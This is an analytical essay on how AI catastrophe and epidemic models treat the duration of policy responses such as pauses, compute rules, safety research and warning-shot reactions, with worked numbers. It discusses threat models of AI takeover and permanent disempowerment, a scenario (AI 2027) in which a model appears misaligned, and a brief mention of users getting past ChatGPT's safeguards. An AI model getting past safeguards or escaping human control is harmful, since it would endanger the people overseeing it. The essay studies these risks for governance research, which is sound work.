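The calculations so far show that the form of a policy response affects a model's results. AI researchers cannot test whether it also matters for real-world predictions, because no AI catastrophe has happened. Epidemiologists can test this in their own field by comparing models with COVID-19 deaths.

*Awareness-driven behavior changes can shift the shape of epidemics away from peaks* (Weitz, Park and colleagues, 2020) contains the closest epidemic equivalent of decay and ratchet. In one version of its model, people reduce contacts according to the number of deaths each day. When deaths fall, people relax and infections rise again, so deaths settle on a plateau where caution just balances the spread of the disease. In the standard version, if one case would infect three people before anyone reacts, and 50 deaths a day are enough to halve transmission,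 deaths level off at about 71 a day.

In another version, people also respond to the total number of deaths so far. That total never falls, so this part of their caution never relaxes, and deaths decline quickly after the peak. As with AI incidents, whether danger persists at a steady level or dies away depends on whether the model assumes a short or a long memory.

The data fit neither version well. In most of the 17 American states that Weitz and colleagues examined, people began to move around more before deaths peaked, although both versions predict that they would wait until afterward. Adding fatigue to the model reproduced this pattern, as long as some other changes, such as wearing masks, lasted. People resumed moving around but kept other precautions, which resembles decay to a floor. *Social divisions and risk perception drive divergent epidemics and large later waves* also includes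 fatigue, and its simulated epidemics have three separate peaks.

*Enhancing long-term forecasting* (Rahmandad, Xu and Ghaffarzadegan, 2022) is the largest comparison of forecasts. It compares 490,210 forecasts of American COVID-19 deaths from 61 models, looking up to 20 weeks ahead. Beyond four or five weeks, models that represented how the disease spreads did better than models that only extrapolated curves. One of the two best models at longer horizons switched restrictions on and off in its main scenario when daily deaths crossed 8 per million. These are correlations, and the successful models differed from the rest in many ways.

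To isolate the effect of behaviour, Rahmandad and colleagues built a simple model in which transmission falls as people perceive a higher risk of death. Perceived risk can rise and fall at different speeds, because people may take up precautions faster than they abandon them. They ran the model with and without this response, from 46 starting dates and in 53 states and territories. The model beat the median forecast of the whole collection when it included the response, but did much worse than the median, and worse than most of the individual models, when it didn't. Removing the response made more difference than removing any of the other features they tested one at a time.

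This is good evidence, with some reservations, that leaving out the response makes a forecast worse. Rahmandad and colleagues designed their model after the event and acknowledge that hindsight probably helped. The states' epidemics influenced one another, so the thousands of comparisons are not all independent. The data also end before vaccines and new variants had much effect. Most importantly, 20 weeks is short compared with the decades in the tables above, so the evidence does not show how people respond to a danger over a generation.

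Omitting the response also biases what researchers infer from past data. *The paradox of neglecting changes in behavior* (Pant, Lalovic and colleagues, 2026) fitted four models to deaths from the first wave of COVID-19 in 20 US jurisdictions, including the District of Columbia. One model assumed constant behaviour, and the other three let people respond to the epidemic. The constant model underestimated how easily the virus spreads before people react. But in all 20 places it overestimated the share of people who would eventually catch the virus, by a median of 3 percentage points, because it assumed that nobody would become more careful.

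The equivalent mistake in AI risk modelling would be to estimate the underlying hazard from years when protective measures were already in force, without accounting for their effect. If the measures later lapsed, the hazard would be higher than the model predicts.

The three response models in that comparison use different equations but gave similar estimates of how easily the virus spreads. In all three, caution depends on current deaths, so it relaxes when deaths fall. Their agreement supports including a response, but it does not help in choosing between a response that fades and one that lasts.

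Gozzi, Perra and Vespignani (2025) come closer to that choice in *Comparative evaluation of behavioral epidemic models using COVID-19 data*. They compared three ways of representing behaviour in nine places, including Bogotá and London, and scored the models' forecasts four weeks ahead. Lower scores are better, and a score of 1 means a model did no better than assuming deaths would stay at their latest level.

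| How the model represents caution | What happens to caution during the forecast | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious people form a separate group, which people join as deaths rise and can leave | Can grow or fade | 0.64 |
| Phone data on how much people move around | Stays at its latest level | 0.67 |
| Transmission falls with the latest deaths and with total deaths so far | Part can fade, part is permanent | 0.83 |

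None of the three models was best everywhere. The model that kept caution frozen did almost as well as the one that let it fade. The half-life arithmetic gives the same result if caution fades over months, since four weeks is then a small fraction of a half-life. The model with a permanent part did worst, but Gozzi and colleagues attribute the gap between it and the leading model to its less flexible behavioural equation, so the result does not isolate the effect of permanence.

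In Santiago de Chile, a model based on phone data and a model with a separate cautious group fitted deaths in the first wave about equally well. But the phone-data model implied that each case would infect 4.2 people if nobody took precautions, while the other implied 1.9, so the fit did not settle how dangerous the disease was. The two models would give very different predictions of what happens when people stop being careful.

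## What remains when a pause or rule on AI expires

Suppose a government forbids AI developers to train stronger models for a year, then lets them carry on as before. The developers still make the same advances a year later, so the pause delays the step hazard without reducing it. Existing models stay in use for the extra year, which adds state hazard. If nobody learns anything about safety during that year, the pause makes a catastrophe slightly more likely.

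In Gan's scenario, a useless one-year pause at the start of the takeoff raises the risk from 75 to 75.7 percent. The increase is small because the models in use then are the weakest of the takeoff. To lower cumulative risk, a pause has to make a change that lasts after it ends.

### Four ways to slow development

The AI Futures Project proposed four rules for the US government and would start with the simplest, a temporary pause. The government could enforce it by making companies use all their compute to serve outside customers. The group sees the pause as a stopgap. Companies might still stockpile training data, and their staff would keep making models cheaper to run.

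The second rule sets minimum shares of compute, for example 70 percent for customers and 25 percent for safety research. Auditors would struggle to tell safety research from work that makes models more capable, so companies would have to publish the code and results of the work done with their safety share. If a company used that share to build stronger models, its competitors could read the research. The published research would still be available to every developer if the government later dropped the rule.

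Under the third rule, companies could use a model for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. The fourth rule, which the group considers the ideal, caps each company's monthly risk. A company could meet the cap by withdrawing a model that misbehaves, choosing a safer but more expensive design, or monitoring its models more closely. Most of these measures cost money for as long as they continue, so companies would have a reason to drop them when the cap ended.

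### Safety knowledge as a stock

Gan models a developer that spends 45 percent of its compute on customers, 50 percent on research that makes models more capable, and 5 percent on safety research. Its compute doubles every six months. Research speed rises with the square root of research compute, so four times the compute doubles the speed.

The stock of safety knowledge, S, lowers the hazard of every later model:

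λ(t) = [h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S).

F is capability, from 0 at the start of the takeoff to 1 at the end, and dF/dt is the speed of development. The function h is the state hazard per month, and k is the step hazard per unit of capability gained. Knowledge provides protection of 1 − e^(−S), whichever rules are in force.

A month of safety research at the usual 5 percent of compute removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard. Because extra compute has diminishing returns, the developer would learn only 2.7 times as fast if it used all its compute for safety.

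Gan used the model to compare the AI Futures Project's options, setting each rule to delay development by a year. He added a pause in which the compute taken from capability research goes to safety research.

| Rule | Risk over the takeoff | Risk if safety research is a quarter as productive |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 75% |
| Minimum shares for customers and safety | 16% | 60% |
| Pause, freed compute goes to safety | 20% | 54% |
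| Pause, all compute serves customers | 63% | 69% |
| Cap on monthly risk | 65% | over 99% |
| Only older models do AI research | 68% | 87% |

The two pauses are equally long, but one leaves three times as much risk as the other. The difference comes mostly from the knowledge that developers gain during the pause.

The cap performs badly because the developer in the simulation meets it by slowing down late in the takeoff, when each extra month is most dangerous. A real company might find better ways to comply, as the AI Futures Project expects.

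### Learning first, then replaying the old path

A regulator may want to promise both a ceiling on the hazard and a limit on the delay. Gan sets the ceiling at 4.9 percent a month, or about 1.6 percent for each of three companies. Gan allows each capability milestone to be delayed by at most 12 months, because the AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American development stopped.

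Without any safety knowledge, the last model of the takeoff would have a hazard 57 times the ceiling, so the developer has to halve that hazard almost six times. With all compute on safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months, for a total of 17.2 months. The developer has 30 months, 18 from a full-speed takeoff and 12 from the permitted delay. If safety research were less than 0.57 times as productive as assumed, 30 months would be too short, and no policy could meet both the ceiling and the limit on delay.

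In Gan's solution, the developer puts all its compute into safety research for 12 months and trains no stronger models. It then follows its old full-speed path exactly one year late. Its compute has quadrupled by then, so it can repeat that path with an eighth of its compute instead of half and keep the rest in safety research.

This policy keeps both promises if safety research is at least 0.69 times as productive as assumed. At that minimum, the policy leaves a risk of 8 percent, while the model's equations would give a full-speed risk of about 88 percent. The full-speed risk is 75 percent if safety research is as productive as assumed.

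The developer serves no customers until month 30. It therefore loses all of the value of its services over the first two years and 13 percent over five years. The five-year loss is modest only because most of the value comes late, when the developer has far more compute and better models. If the regulator could rule out any productivity below the assumed level, 7.5 months of learning would be enough. The developer could then keep 39 percent of its compute for customers, and the five-year loss would fall to 4.1 percent, with the risk again at 8 percent.

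The learning year supplies only about two fifths of the safety knowledge that the last model needs. The rest comes from the 18 months of replay, so the rule has to hold for 30 months. If the rule lapses after the first year and the developer goes back to spending half its compute on capability research and 5 percent on safety, the same equations give a risk of about 32 percent instead of 8 percent at the minimum productivity. The hazard ends up at about ten times the ceiling.

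### Where the numbers come from

Five of the inputs are the AI Futures Project's judgements: the 18-month takeoff, the 75 percent risk, the 40 percent risk under a cap, the three companies and the one year China would need to catch up. The group offered its risk figures "for the sake of example" in a post it wrote after less than a week of brainstorming. Gan chose the rest, including the compute shares, the square-root rule and the equal split between state and step hazard. The six-month doubling time matches the growth of training compute since the early 2010s.

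Gan derived the most important number, 8.3 percent a month, by treating the cap as a 12-month pause and calculating how fast safety research must be for that pause to lower the risk from 75 to 40 percent. This assumes that the whole improvement comes from lasting knowledge. The AI Futures Project expects part of the improvement to come from withdrawn models, safer designs and monitoring, which might end with the cap.

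If lasting knowledge accounted for only half of the reduction in cumulative hazard, safety research would be about 39% as productive as Gan assumes, and no policy could keep both promises.

The 75 percent full-speed risk is well above the median risks of 5 to 10 percent in surveys of AI researchers, but this matters little for whether the two promises are compatible. When Gan reran the scenario with full-speed risks of 25, 10 and 5 percent, the minimum productivities stayed at 0.57 and 0.69 because he lowered the ceiling in proportion to the hazard.

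### When safety knowledge loses value

Gan also tests a version in which knowledge loses value as capability rises, so that half of what a developer knows at the start of the takeoff is still useful at the end. In this version, learning first and then replaying requires safety research to be 1.07 times as productive as his central estimate, up from 0.69 times. A regulator relying on that estimate could therefore no longer promise to meet both the ceiling and the deadline.

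A pause with safety research still helps. If all the knowledge survives, pausing for a year at the start and then replaying the old path lowers the risk from 75 to 15 percent. If half survives, the risk falls to 31 percent.

This kind of decay has no fixed half-life in years, because its rate depends on how fast capability advances. Knowledge does not decay during a pause. At full speed, the developer covers the upper half of the capability range in the last three months of the takeoff and loses 29 percent of its existing knowledge in that time.

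One argument for pausing later is that knowledge fades. Another, which the AI Futures Project gives for preferring late delay, is that stronger AI systems could do more of the safety research themselves. Gan tested both arguments with a 12-month pause. When safety research became three times as productive over the takeoff but knowledge kept its value, pausing at the start was still best. When knowledge faded but productivity stayed the same, waiting had almost no benefit. With both effects together, the best starting date moved to month nine, and the risk was 27 percent instead of 30. Waiting is also risky because an expected late pause may never happen.

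### Compute that accumulates during a pause

The case against temporary pauses often rests on "overhang", the idea that progress held back during a pause arrives all at once when the pause ends. The essay *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* explains it with a hypothetical five-year ban on improving AI. Chips keep getting better during the ban, so when it ends, developers can train with far more compute than before, and capabilities may rise rapidly until they return to their old trend.

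The learn-then-replay policy relies on the same growth in compute. If the rule lapses and the developer goes back to using half its compute, it has four times as much research compute as it had at the same stage of the old path, and it progresses twice as fast.

The speed advantage then shrinks to about a third by the end, because compute was also growing on the old path. The takeoff lasts 11 months instead of 18 and ends only five months late, so more than half of the delay disappears.

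AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* says a limit on training compute leads to rapid progress later only if progress can catch up with its old trend and either the limit ends suddenly or developers evade it. A limit could end suddenly because its expiry date passes, a court strikes it down, or a government panics about a foreign rival. Full catch-up is unlikely because developers learn from each large training run how to do a larger one. The model leaves out this learning, so it may overstate how fast a developer could move after a pause.

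According to *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies*, overhang is uncommon, and in the closest case, land speed records, it was partial and did not last. This history is weak evidence about AI, because development of few technologies has stopped while their main input kept doubling every six months.

### When faster development is more dangerous

A developer that passes through each capability level in half the time faces half as much state hazard. If monthly step hazard is proportional to speed, moving twice as fast leaves total step hazard unchanged, because the monthly hazard doubles but the number of months halves.

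Step hazard could also rise more than proportionally with speed, for example if developers had less time to examine one model before training the next. Faster development would then add risk. Gan notes that his results depend on ruling this out.

To isolate the effect of speed, suppose that safety research achieves nothing. A 12-month pause at the start adds 0.028 to the cumulative hazard while the developer waits. The developer then moves faster, which removes 0.201, so the risk falls from 75 to 70 percent. A pause that starts after month 12.8 raises the risk, because the models in use during the wait are more dangerous. Starting at month 15 raises it to 83 percent.

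If the monthly step hazard instead grows with the square of speed, step hazard rises by 0.287 after the pause. This outweighs the saving in state hazard, and the risk goes up to 78 percent. The early pause stops helping once the exponent on speed, which nobody has measured, passes about 1.6.

If safety research works, faster development also makes the developer's last models less safe, because about seven fewer months of development means about seven fewer months of ordinary safety research. The table combines these effects for a 12-month pause in which the freed compute goes to safety research, again assuming that step hazard is proportional to speed.

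| What safety research achieves | Risk if the developer returns to using half its compute | Risk if a rule holds it to its old path |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70% | 76% |
| Knowledge, half of which survives | 33% | 31% |
| Knowledge, all of which survives | 20% | 15% |

The two columns assume slightly different starting dates, but this makes little difference. When safety research works, letting the rule lapse is worse than keeping it by up to 5 percentage points, but when the research achieves nothing, keeping the rule is worse because it prolongs a dangerous period.

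*Against "argument from overhang risk"* argues that critics of pauses let a second-order effect outweigh the first-order one. The scenario supports this objection if knowledge lasts, because the pause then lowers the risk by about 55 points even when the developer speeds up afterwards. The objection is weaker if safety research achieves little or if step hazard grows steeply with speed.

In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith thinks even a temporary slowdown could make a significant difference. He worries about overhang because accumulated progress could harm a society that has not adapted to it. None of these percentages include that harm.

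### Which has to last

Knowledge is the more important of the two. It cuts the risk in the scenario from 75 to about 20 percent, even if the rule ends after a year. A rule that lasts only as long as the pause and produces no knowledge achieves little and may do harm.

*The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* raises the concern that society might never lift a ban. Even a permanent ban would not remove the need for safety research. Suppose developers stay at the first capability level of the takeoff indefinitely. If safety research achieves nothing, state hazard (the risk from remaining at that level) alone accumulates to a 25 percent risk over ten years. With ordinary safety research, the risk never exceeds 3 percent, because the hazard falls fast enough for its total over time to stay finite.

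The rule still has to last long enough for developers to learn, and growing compute makes a lasting rule harder to sustain between rival countries. In the example from *Agreements Have a Clock*, a country six months behind would need 12 months to reach the frozen frontier if it secretly broke an agreement at the start. After two years of compliance, it would need less than six months, because it would have far more compute. The other side would then have less time to respond and need more expensive monitoring. Cooperation remains worthwhile for both countries until month 18.9, or month 25.5 if both also commit to safety research that the other can verify. *AI 2040: Plan A* proposes a five-year pause, from 2035 to 2040.

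The AI Futures Project recognises that compute stored up under an international agreement could cause a very fast takeoff if the agreement collapsed. It proposes "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each side would lose its compute if the agreement failed. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* treats a breakdown of the agreement as a bigger risk than a secret project.

A rule can also end gradually. AI Impacts suggests a compute ceiling that rises over time, or a switch to safety tests of large training runs, so that developers never get all the stored compute at once. In the scenario, a regulator could raise the permitted research share in steps from an eighth towards half, and slow down if safety research proved less productive than expected. A commenter on *AI pause will likely backfire* similarly argued that a pause is useful only if governments spend it building institutions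 that reduce risk afterwards.

A modeller can represent all this by separating the protection that depends on a rule from the protection that comes from knowledge:

λ(t) = λ₀(t) × (1 − P_rule(t)) × e^(−S(t)).

When the rule lapses, P_rule drops to zero but S remains, although its value may shrink as models get stronger. The underlying hazard λ₀ also changes, because developers leave a pause with more compute than they had when it began. In the earlier formulas, λ₀ is the same whether or not a rule ever existed, which is not true for a pause on AI development.

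## What published AI risk models assume

A reader can usually work out how long the policy response in a model lasts, even if the modeller never mentions it, by asking three questions:

- Can protection fall without a decision to lower it?
- Does today's policy depend on past policy?
- What happens to protection after the last modelled event?

If protection can fall without anyone choosing to reduce it, the model contains decay or drift, and one of its parameters sets the speed. Otherwise, protection lasts until somebody in the model chooses to reduce it, so its duration depends on who chooses and what they want. A model can contain a ratchet or hysteresis if today's policy depends on past policy. Without that dependence, the response is exactly as strict as current conditions require. What happens to protection after the last modelled event, which might be an accident, the arrival of superintelligence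 or the final year, is also an assumption.

### One probability for the whole response

Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI multiplies six probabilities, each conditional on the steps before it. The first is a 65 percent chance that developers will be able to build the relevant kind of advanced AI by 2070, and the other five are 80, 40, 65, 40 and 95 percent. The product is about 5 percent, an estimate he later raised to more than 10 percent. Society's response is mostly reflected in the fifth probability, the 40 percent chance that AI systems that have already done enormous damage go on to disempower humanity permanently. In the other 60 percent of cases, people correct the problem.

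The chain of probabilities doesn't model change over time, so the 60 percent is right only if a correction made in 2045 holds until 2070. Suppose that a quarter of corrections lapse before then, and that each lapse brings another 40 percent chance of disempowerment. The fifth probability then rises from 40 to 46 percent, and the product from 5.1 to 5.9 percent. Even if every correction lapsed once, the product would reach only 8.2 percent. The assumption that corrections last matters less here than in a model with an unlimited horizon, because the steps before any accident already remove most of the risk.

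People who state a single "p(doom)", usually their probability that humanity goes extinct this century, also assume some policy response. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) reports that forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus put extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 9 percent on average, with AI contributing about 8 points. Two forecasters could both arrive at 8 percent with different assumptions about the hazard and how long policy lasts. Suppose Anna thinks AI's hazard is 0.22 percent a year and that a permanent law will halve it. Ben thinks the hazard is 0.115 percent a year and that society's response will halve it at first but fade with a half-life of three years. If the government dropped all its measures tomorrow, Anna's estimate should rise to 15 percent, while Ben's would barely change.

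### Planners who choose policy afresh

Trammell and Aschenbrenner are open about the role of past policy, since they call the optimal policy history-independent. Their equations show what that means. The planner keeps a share x of what society could consume and gives up the rest for safety. The hazard is proportional to A^α × x^β, where A is the level of technology. Once it is worth giving up anything, the planner sets

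x = (δ̄ × β × A^(α+γ−1) × v)^(−1/(β+γ−1)),

where v is the expected value of civilisation's future, γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value, and δ̄ scales the hazard. Neither past values of x nor past accidents appear in the formula. Protection is 1 − x^β, and it grows as society gets richer because a rich society has less use for another unit of consumption and more to lose.

Protection in this model falls only if the planner decides to lower it, but the planner revises that decision constantly. In the simulation, α is 1, β is 2 and γ is 1.5, and protection is 75 percent when x is 0.5. If the level of technology temporarily fell by a tenth, the planner would cut protection to about 72 percent and restore it afterwards, making both changes faster than most legislatures would.

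The larger difference from real legislation is that the planner never stops tightening. Technology grows by 2 percent a year in the simulation, which raises the hazard that would exist without any measures. The planner has to cut x by 1 percent a year to keep the actual hazard constant. In the long run it cuts x by 1.2 percent a year, so the hazard falls by 0.4 percent a year. If legislators froze the rules at any point, the hazard would rise by 2 percent a year, and catastrophe would eventually be certain. A ratchet that only preserves the highest level of protection reached so far is therefore not enough for long-term survival.

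Trammell and Aschenbrenner use their model to argue that faster growth often makes long-term survival more likely, but this depends partly on a planner who responds promptly. Suppose technology jumps ahead by 22 percent, or ten years' growth, after tightening has begun. If the planner tightens policy at once, the hazard falls by 4 percent. If policy doesn't change, the hazard rises by 22 percent and stays there until it does. Faster growth can also bring forward technical solutions, which don't depend on legislation.

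The simulation fits the present poorly. Trammell and Aschenbrenner suggest reading its first year as 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers became possible. The planner starts giving up consumption for safety only around year 100, so the best policy until about 2049 is to give up none. They acknowledge that this may be unappealing and note that a small change to the hazard function avoids this result.

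In economist Charles Jones's 2024 model, as Bostrom (2026) summarises it in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a planner decides how long to run an AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant annual risk of extinction. The policy response is the date on which the planner switches the AI off. There is no protection before that date and complete, permanent protection afterwards.

In a simple version of this problem, AI raises consumption by 10 percent a year and carries an annual hazard of 1 percent. Running the AI for another year is worthwhile until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that this ratio was about five in the United States in 2019. If utility is logarithmic, the ratio rises by 0.1 a year, so a planner starting at five switches the AI off after 50 years, having accepted a cumulative risk of 39 percent.

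If the shutdown is a law with the 19-year half-life of an American federal agency, and repealing it brings the same AI back, the total risk, counting the century after the shutdown, rises to about 70 percent. Trammell and Aschenbrenner make a related criticism of a growing literature in which "stagnation is perfectly safe". If other dangerous technologies already exist, switching off one of them does not reduce the hazard to zero.

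Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, moves from stopping AI to paying for safety. How long the protection lasts then depends on what the money buys. Inspectors protect people only while the budget lasts, whereas safety research can leave knowledge behind. A spending figure alone therefore doesn't determine a path for P(t).

Growiec and Prettner also use an optimising planner, who spends on safety before the arrival of "transformative AI", meaning AI that outperforms people at every economically valuable task. They treat a takeover by such an AI as irreversible, so policy has no role after it. In some of their cases the planner would prefer never to develop the technology. That choice works only if every later government makes it too. Yet they argue that a world which kept slow human decision-making in charge would be "unsustainable over a longer time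 frame", because motivated people could exploit the unused technology. People would have a similar incentive to break a permanent ban.

Bostrom asks when to launch superintelligence if the only goal is the interests of people alive today. Before the launch, people die at a constant rate m₀. After a successful launch they die at a much lower constant rate m₁. He assumes that the probability of a catastrophic launch "declines gradually as safety work advances", which makes safety progress a ratchet. If that probability falls at a constant proportional rate r, the launch that gives the longest life expectancy comes when it reaches

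(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r).

His starting example uses remaining life expectancies of 40 years without superintelligence and 1,400 years with it. If the launch risk starts at 50 percent and halves every three years, the best plan is to wait 7.2 years and launch at a risk of 9.5 percent. The calculation assumes that nothing ends the wait early. If public support for waiting ended after three years and the launch followed immediately, the risk would be 25 percent.

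Knowledge could also lose some of its value as models change. If the launch risk then halved only every six years, the best wait would lengthen to 9.2 years and the risk at launch would be 17 percent. If it halved only every 24 years, the best wait would shrink to 3.6 years, because waiting would reduce the risk so little. This matches Bostrom's finding that very fast and very slow safety progress both favour an early launch.

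For many settings he recommends moving quickly to the necessary capability, then pausing briefly before full deployment. A short pause requires less patience from a government than a long one. After a successful launch, mortality stays at m₁, so superintelligence takes over protecting people and never gets worse at it.

### Rules that change what companies want

Unlike a planner, who decides everything directly, a regulator has to influence companies. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model companies that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a company's chance of building artificial general intelligence first, while safety makes a catastrophe less likely but slows the company down. When more companies share the same pool of resources, more of the pool goes to speed.

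In this model, policy lowers risk "by changing equilibrium incentives". Possible measures include merging companies, regulating their resources, helping them make binding commitments and having a cautious public developer enter the race. A change in incentives lasts as long as the condition that produced it. Lifting a limit on resources could restore the old incentives almost immediately, but undoing a merger would take longer. If a resource limit had a 10 percent chance of repeal each year, it would have a 59 percent chance of lasting through a five-year race.

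A rule could also become harmful while its text stayed the same. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find a critical market size, above which companies race even though they expect success to leave them worse off. More resources per company always speed up the race, but their effect on the danger of the resulting AI changes sign at the critical size. A fixed limit on resources could therefore reduce the danger on one side of that size and increase it on the other. If the market grew past it, P(t) could turn negative without any vote to change the rule.

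*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) goes further towards explaining why a regulator would keep a rule. In its model, people learn whether a technology is dangerous by using more of it and by waiting. The company gains more than society if the technology turns out well, or suffers less if it turns out badly. The regulator sets an "adaptive speed limit", a cap on the technology's scale in each period that responds to new information. A company that exceeds the cap faces an infinite penalty, so every company complies.

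Suppose a technology is equally likely to be good or bad, and a year of waiting reveals which. It is worth 1 a year to society if it is good and −2 a year if it is bad, and nobody can withdraw it after deployment. Over two years, deploying immediately is worth −1 on average, while waiting is worth 0.5. A company that bears only a tenth of the harm expects 0.8 from deploying and 0.5 from waiting, so it deploys. To prevent this, the regulator sets the cap at zero for the first year, then raises it if the technology turns out to be good and leaves it at zero if not.

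After bad news, the regulator has no reason to lift the cap. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove more generally that, if there are finitely many possible levels of technology, the adaptive speed limit is essentially the only policy that gives the best worst-case guarantee and remains worth keeping after every possible history. The regulator doesn't need to bind its successors, as long as they share its aims.

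A new government might give the harm less weight. In the example, a government that gave it as little weight as the company does would lift the cap in the first year. After bad news, even that government would keep the cap, because it would now lose 0.2 a year from deployment. The cap is therefore most likely to be lifted before the evidence arrives, which is also when people argue most about AI rules.

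The cap has a ratchet that favours the company. Koh and Sanguanmoo require each period's cap to be at least as high as the last, because nobody can withdraw the technology. An accident can stop the cap from rising but cannot lower it. They also describe an extension in which a dangerous technology can become safe as institutions and safety research catch up. It cannot become dangerous again, so safeguards never decay. They concede that "perhaps policy action will not materialize even if warranted", but this concerns whether the response starts, not how long it lasts.

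### A scenario and a simulation

*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by the AI Futures Project, has two endings, which diverge when a committee of officials and company executives decides whether to keep using a model that appears misaligned. In the slowdown ending, the committee restricts the model, returns to an older one it trusts more, and rebuilds from there. The government pools the leading companies' computing power in one project, and the story ends with superintelligence that obeys the people in charge.

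In the slowdown ending of AI 2027, one committee vote produces a response that nobody reverses before superintelligence arrives and takes over protecting people. A story can follow only one path, so this is not a forecast that such votes hold. But the whole difference between the two endings depends on one committee's decision during a race against China, and its members could vote again a month later.

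The same group's later plan partly addresses this weakness. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan would slow research, force AI companies to be more transparent and spread power across more companies and countries. Spreading power would require more people to agree before the slowdown ends, but it would also let more people break it alone.

Cebrian, Gómez and Fernández Llorca (2025), in *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models*, let protection fall without a decision. They simulate a supervisory body that receives reports of AI risks from ordinary users, organised volunteers and experts, and cannot process them all. Each processed report leads to a fix, such as a patch to a model. Let O be how often a type of risk occurs and M the number of reports about it that supervisors process in a month. Between a minimum and a maximum, O changes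 each month by

δ_O − γ_O × M,

where γ_O is the reduction from each processed report and δ_O is the speed at which a neglected risk returns.

Supervisors therefore have to process δ_O / γ_O reports a month to keep a risk where it is. If they stop, the risk rises at a constant rate. For example, if δ_O is a twentieth of the distance between the minimum and the maximum, a fully suppressed risk returns to its maximum in 20 months, and half of the protection is gone after ten. Like the compute threshold, this protection falls to zero and has no fixed half-life.

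The simulation has a second, less visible source of decay, because Cebrian and colleagues set the supervisors' monthly capacity from the first three months of reports. Their standard runs give supervisors half the capacity they would need to process everything. They separately project that AI incidents worldwide, which exceeded 500 a month by late 2023, could reach about 1,000 a month by 2030 in the middle case, or more than 2,500 in the worst case. If reports grew in the same proportion and capacity stayed fixed, supervisors could process 25 percent of the workload in the middle case and 10 percent in the worst case.

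Neglect also discourages reporting. When supervisors process a smaller share of a group's reports than expected, the group's incentive to report falls, to as little as half its normal level. In the simulation, supervisors who concentrate on the most serious reports suppress security and alignment risks, but problems with user experience and content moderation return. The users who would notice these problems have less reason to report them, so supervisors can see less concern while the danger rises.

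There is little evidence on how long these fixes last. In one example, Cebrian and colleagues treat a June 2023 update to ChatGPT, which made it harder for users to get past the model's safeguards, as similar to regulation. Prompts designed to get past the safeguards became less common, but the data end in December 2023, and six months is too short to distinguish a permanent fix from one with a half-life of several years. The simulation could also err in the opposite direction from the planner models. If most patches keep working without further attention, neglected risks would return more slowly than the simulation assumes.

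### Arguments about warning shots

Much of the discussion about society's response to AI danger uses no equations. It centres on whether a warning shot would lead to action, and sceptics argue that many conditions would have to be met. An accident has to happen early enough for governments to react. People have to see it as a single shocking event rather than one more step in a gradual change, be surprised by it, and blame AI for it. Their anger has to turn against further AI development, and somebody needs a workable policy ready.

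An AI-assisted pandemic shows how hard it is to meet all these conditions at once. Everyone would notice the pandemic, but investigators might never establish that AI helped design the pathogen. Governments might also respond by using more AI to develop vaccines. A cyberattack on a power grid would be easier to trace to AI, but companies could present stronger AI as the best defence against the next attack.

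These conditions all concern the start of a response. A warning shot could meet every one of them and still lead to a law that lapses after four years.

COVID-19 is the example sceptics cite most often. The pandemic killed somewhere between 15 and 35 million people, yet governments have done little of the cheap preparation that would help against the next one, such as stockpiling protective equipment, monitoring wastewater and cleaning indoor air. Governments did respond very strongly at first, closing schools and borders within weeks in 2020, but the response faded within a few years to a low, lasting level. A model that treats this as no response misses the difference between a response that fades and one that never starts.

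More encouragingly, several responses to nuclear accidents and ozone depletion have lasted for decades. Countries agreed two conventions within five months of the Chernobyl accident in 1986, one on notifying other countries of an accident and one on providing help. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the American nuclear industry set up its own inspection body, which later served as a model for a worldwide one. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 let countries start with modest limits on ozone-destroying chemicals and tighten them later, and they have since phased out about 98 percent of these chemicals.

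The cases shared favorable conditions that AI may lack. Before Chernobyl, the Soviet Union already belonged to an international agency with technical experts. Before the ozone agreement, manufacturers had substitutes for the chemicals it restricted. These conditions made agreement quick and may have helped it last, since few countries had a reason to leave. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, the same nuclear agency produced only a non-binding action plan.

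People remember Chernobyl and the ozone hole partly because lasting agreements followed, so generalising from these cases overstates how long a typical response lasts. A response can also last without giving much protection. A duty to notify neighbouring countries reduces the harm from a nuclear accident that has already happened, but it would contribute little to P(t) for an irreversible loss of control over AI, because the notification would come too late.

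Other writers think that governments may act before any disaster, because politicians who understood that AI could kill them too would treat it like a hostile power. A response based on a forecast could fade if the predicted danger failed to appear on schedule, rather than because memories of an accident faded. Some proposals specify a duration. Bostrom notes that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who call for a global ban on advanced AI, propose a treaty of unlimited duration, although they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually.

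Neglecting duration matters even in a rough calculation. Suppose that a warning shot has a 50 percent chance of producing a response that halves a constant hazard of 2 percent a year. Over thirty years, making the response certain would double the expected reduction in hazard, while making it permanent instead of letting it decay with a half-life of three years would multiply the reduction by about seven.

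### When the simpler assumption does little harm

Modellers can reasonably hold policy fixed when the horizon is short, because duration then hardly matters. Over an 18-month takeoff, a response with a half-life of three years keeps about 85 percent of a ratchet's benefit. The same reasoning applies to Bostrom's brief pause before deployment, but not to Trammell and Aschenbrenner, who add up the hazard over an unlimited future, or to Jones's planner, whose shutdown has to last forever.

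Simplicity is another reason to assume that policy has no memory. With this assumption, Trammell and Aschenbrenner can find policy at each moment from current technology and the value of the future. If laws were hard to reverse, the planner would have to consider how today's law limits later choices, and the model would need another variable to track the laws already in force. Koh and Sanguanmoo say they deliberately leave out the time that institutions and safety research need, to isolate the role of learning, and this narrow focus makes their results useful.

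Testing an alternative assumption is often easier than solving a full model of politics. Gan reruns his scenario with safety knowledge that loses value as AI advances. A modeller can do something similar with policy by reporting the result once with a permanent response and once with a response that fades in a few years. If the conclusion holds in both cases, the reader need not worry about how long the response lasts.

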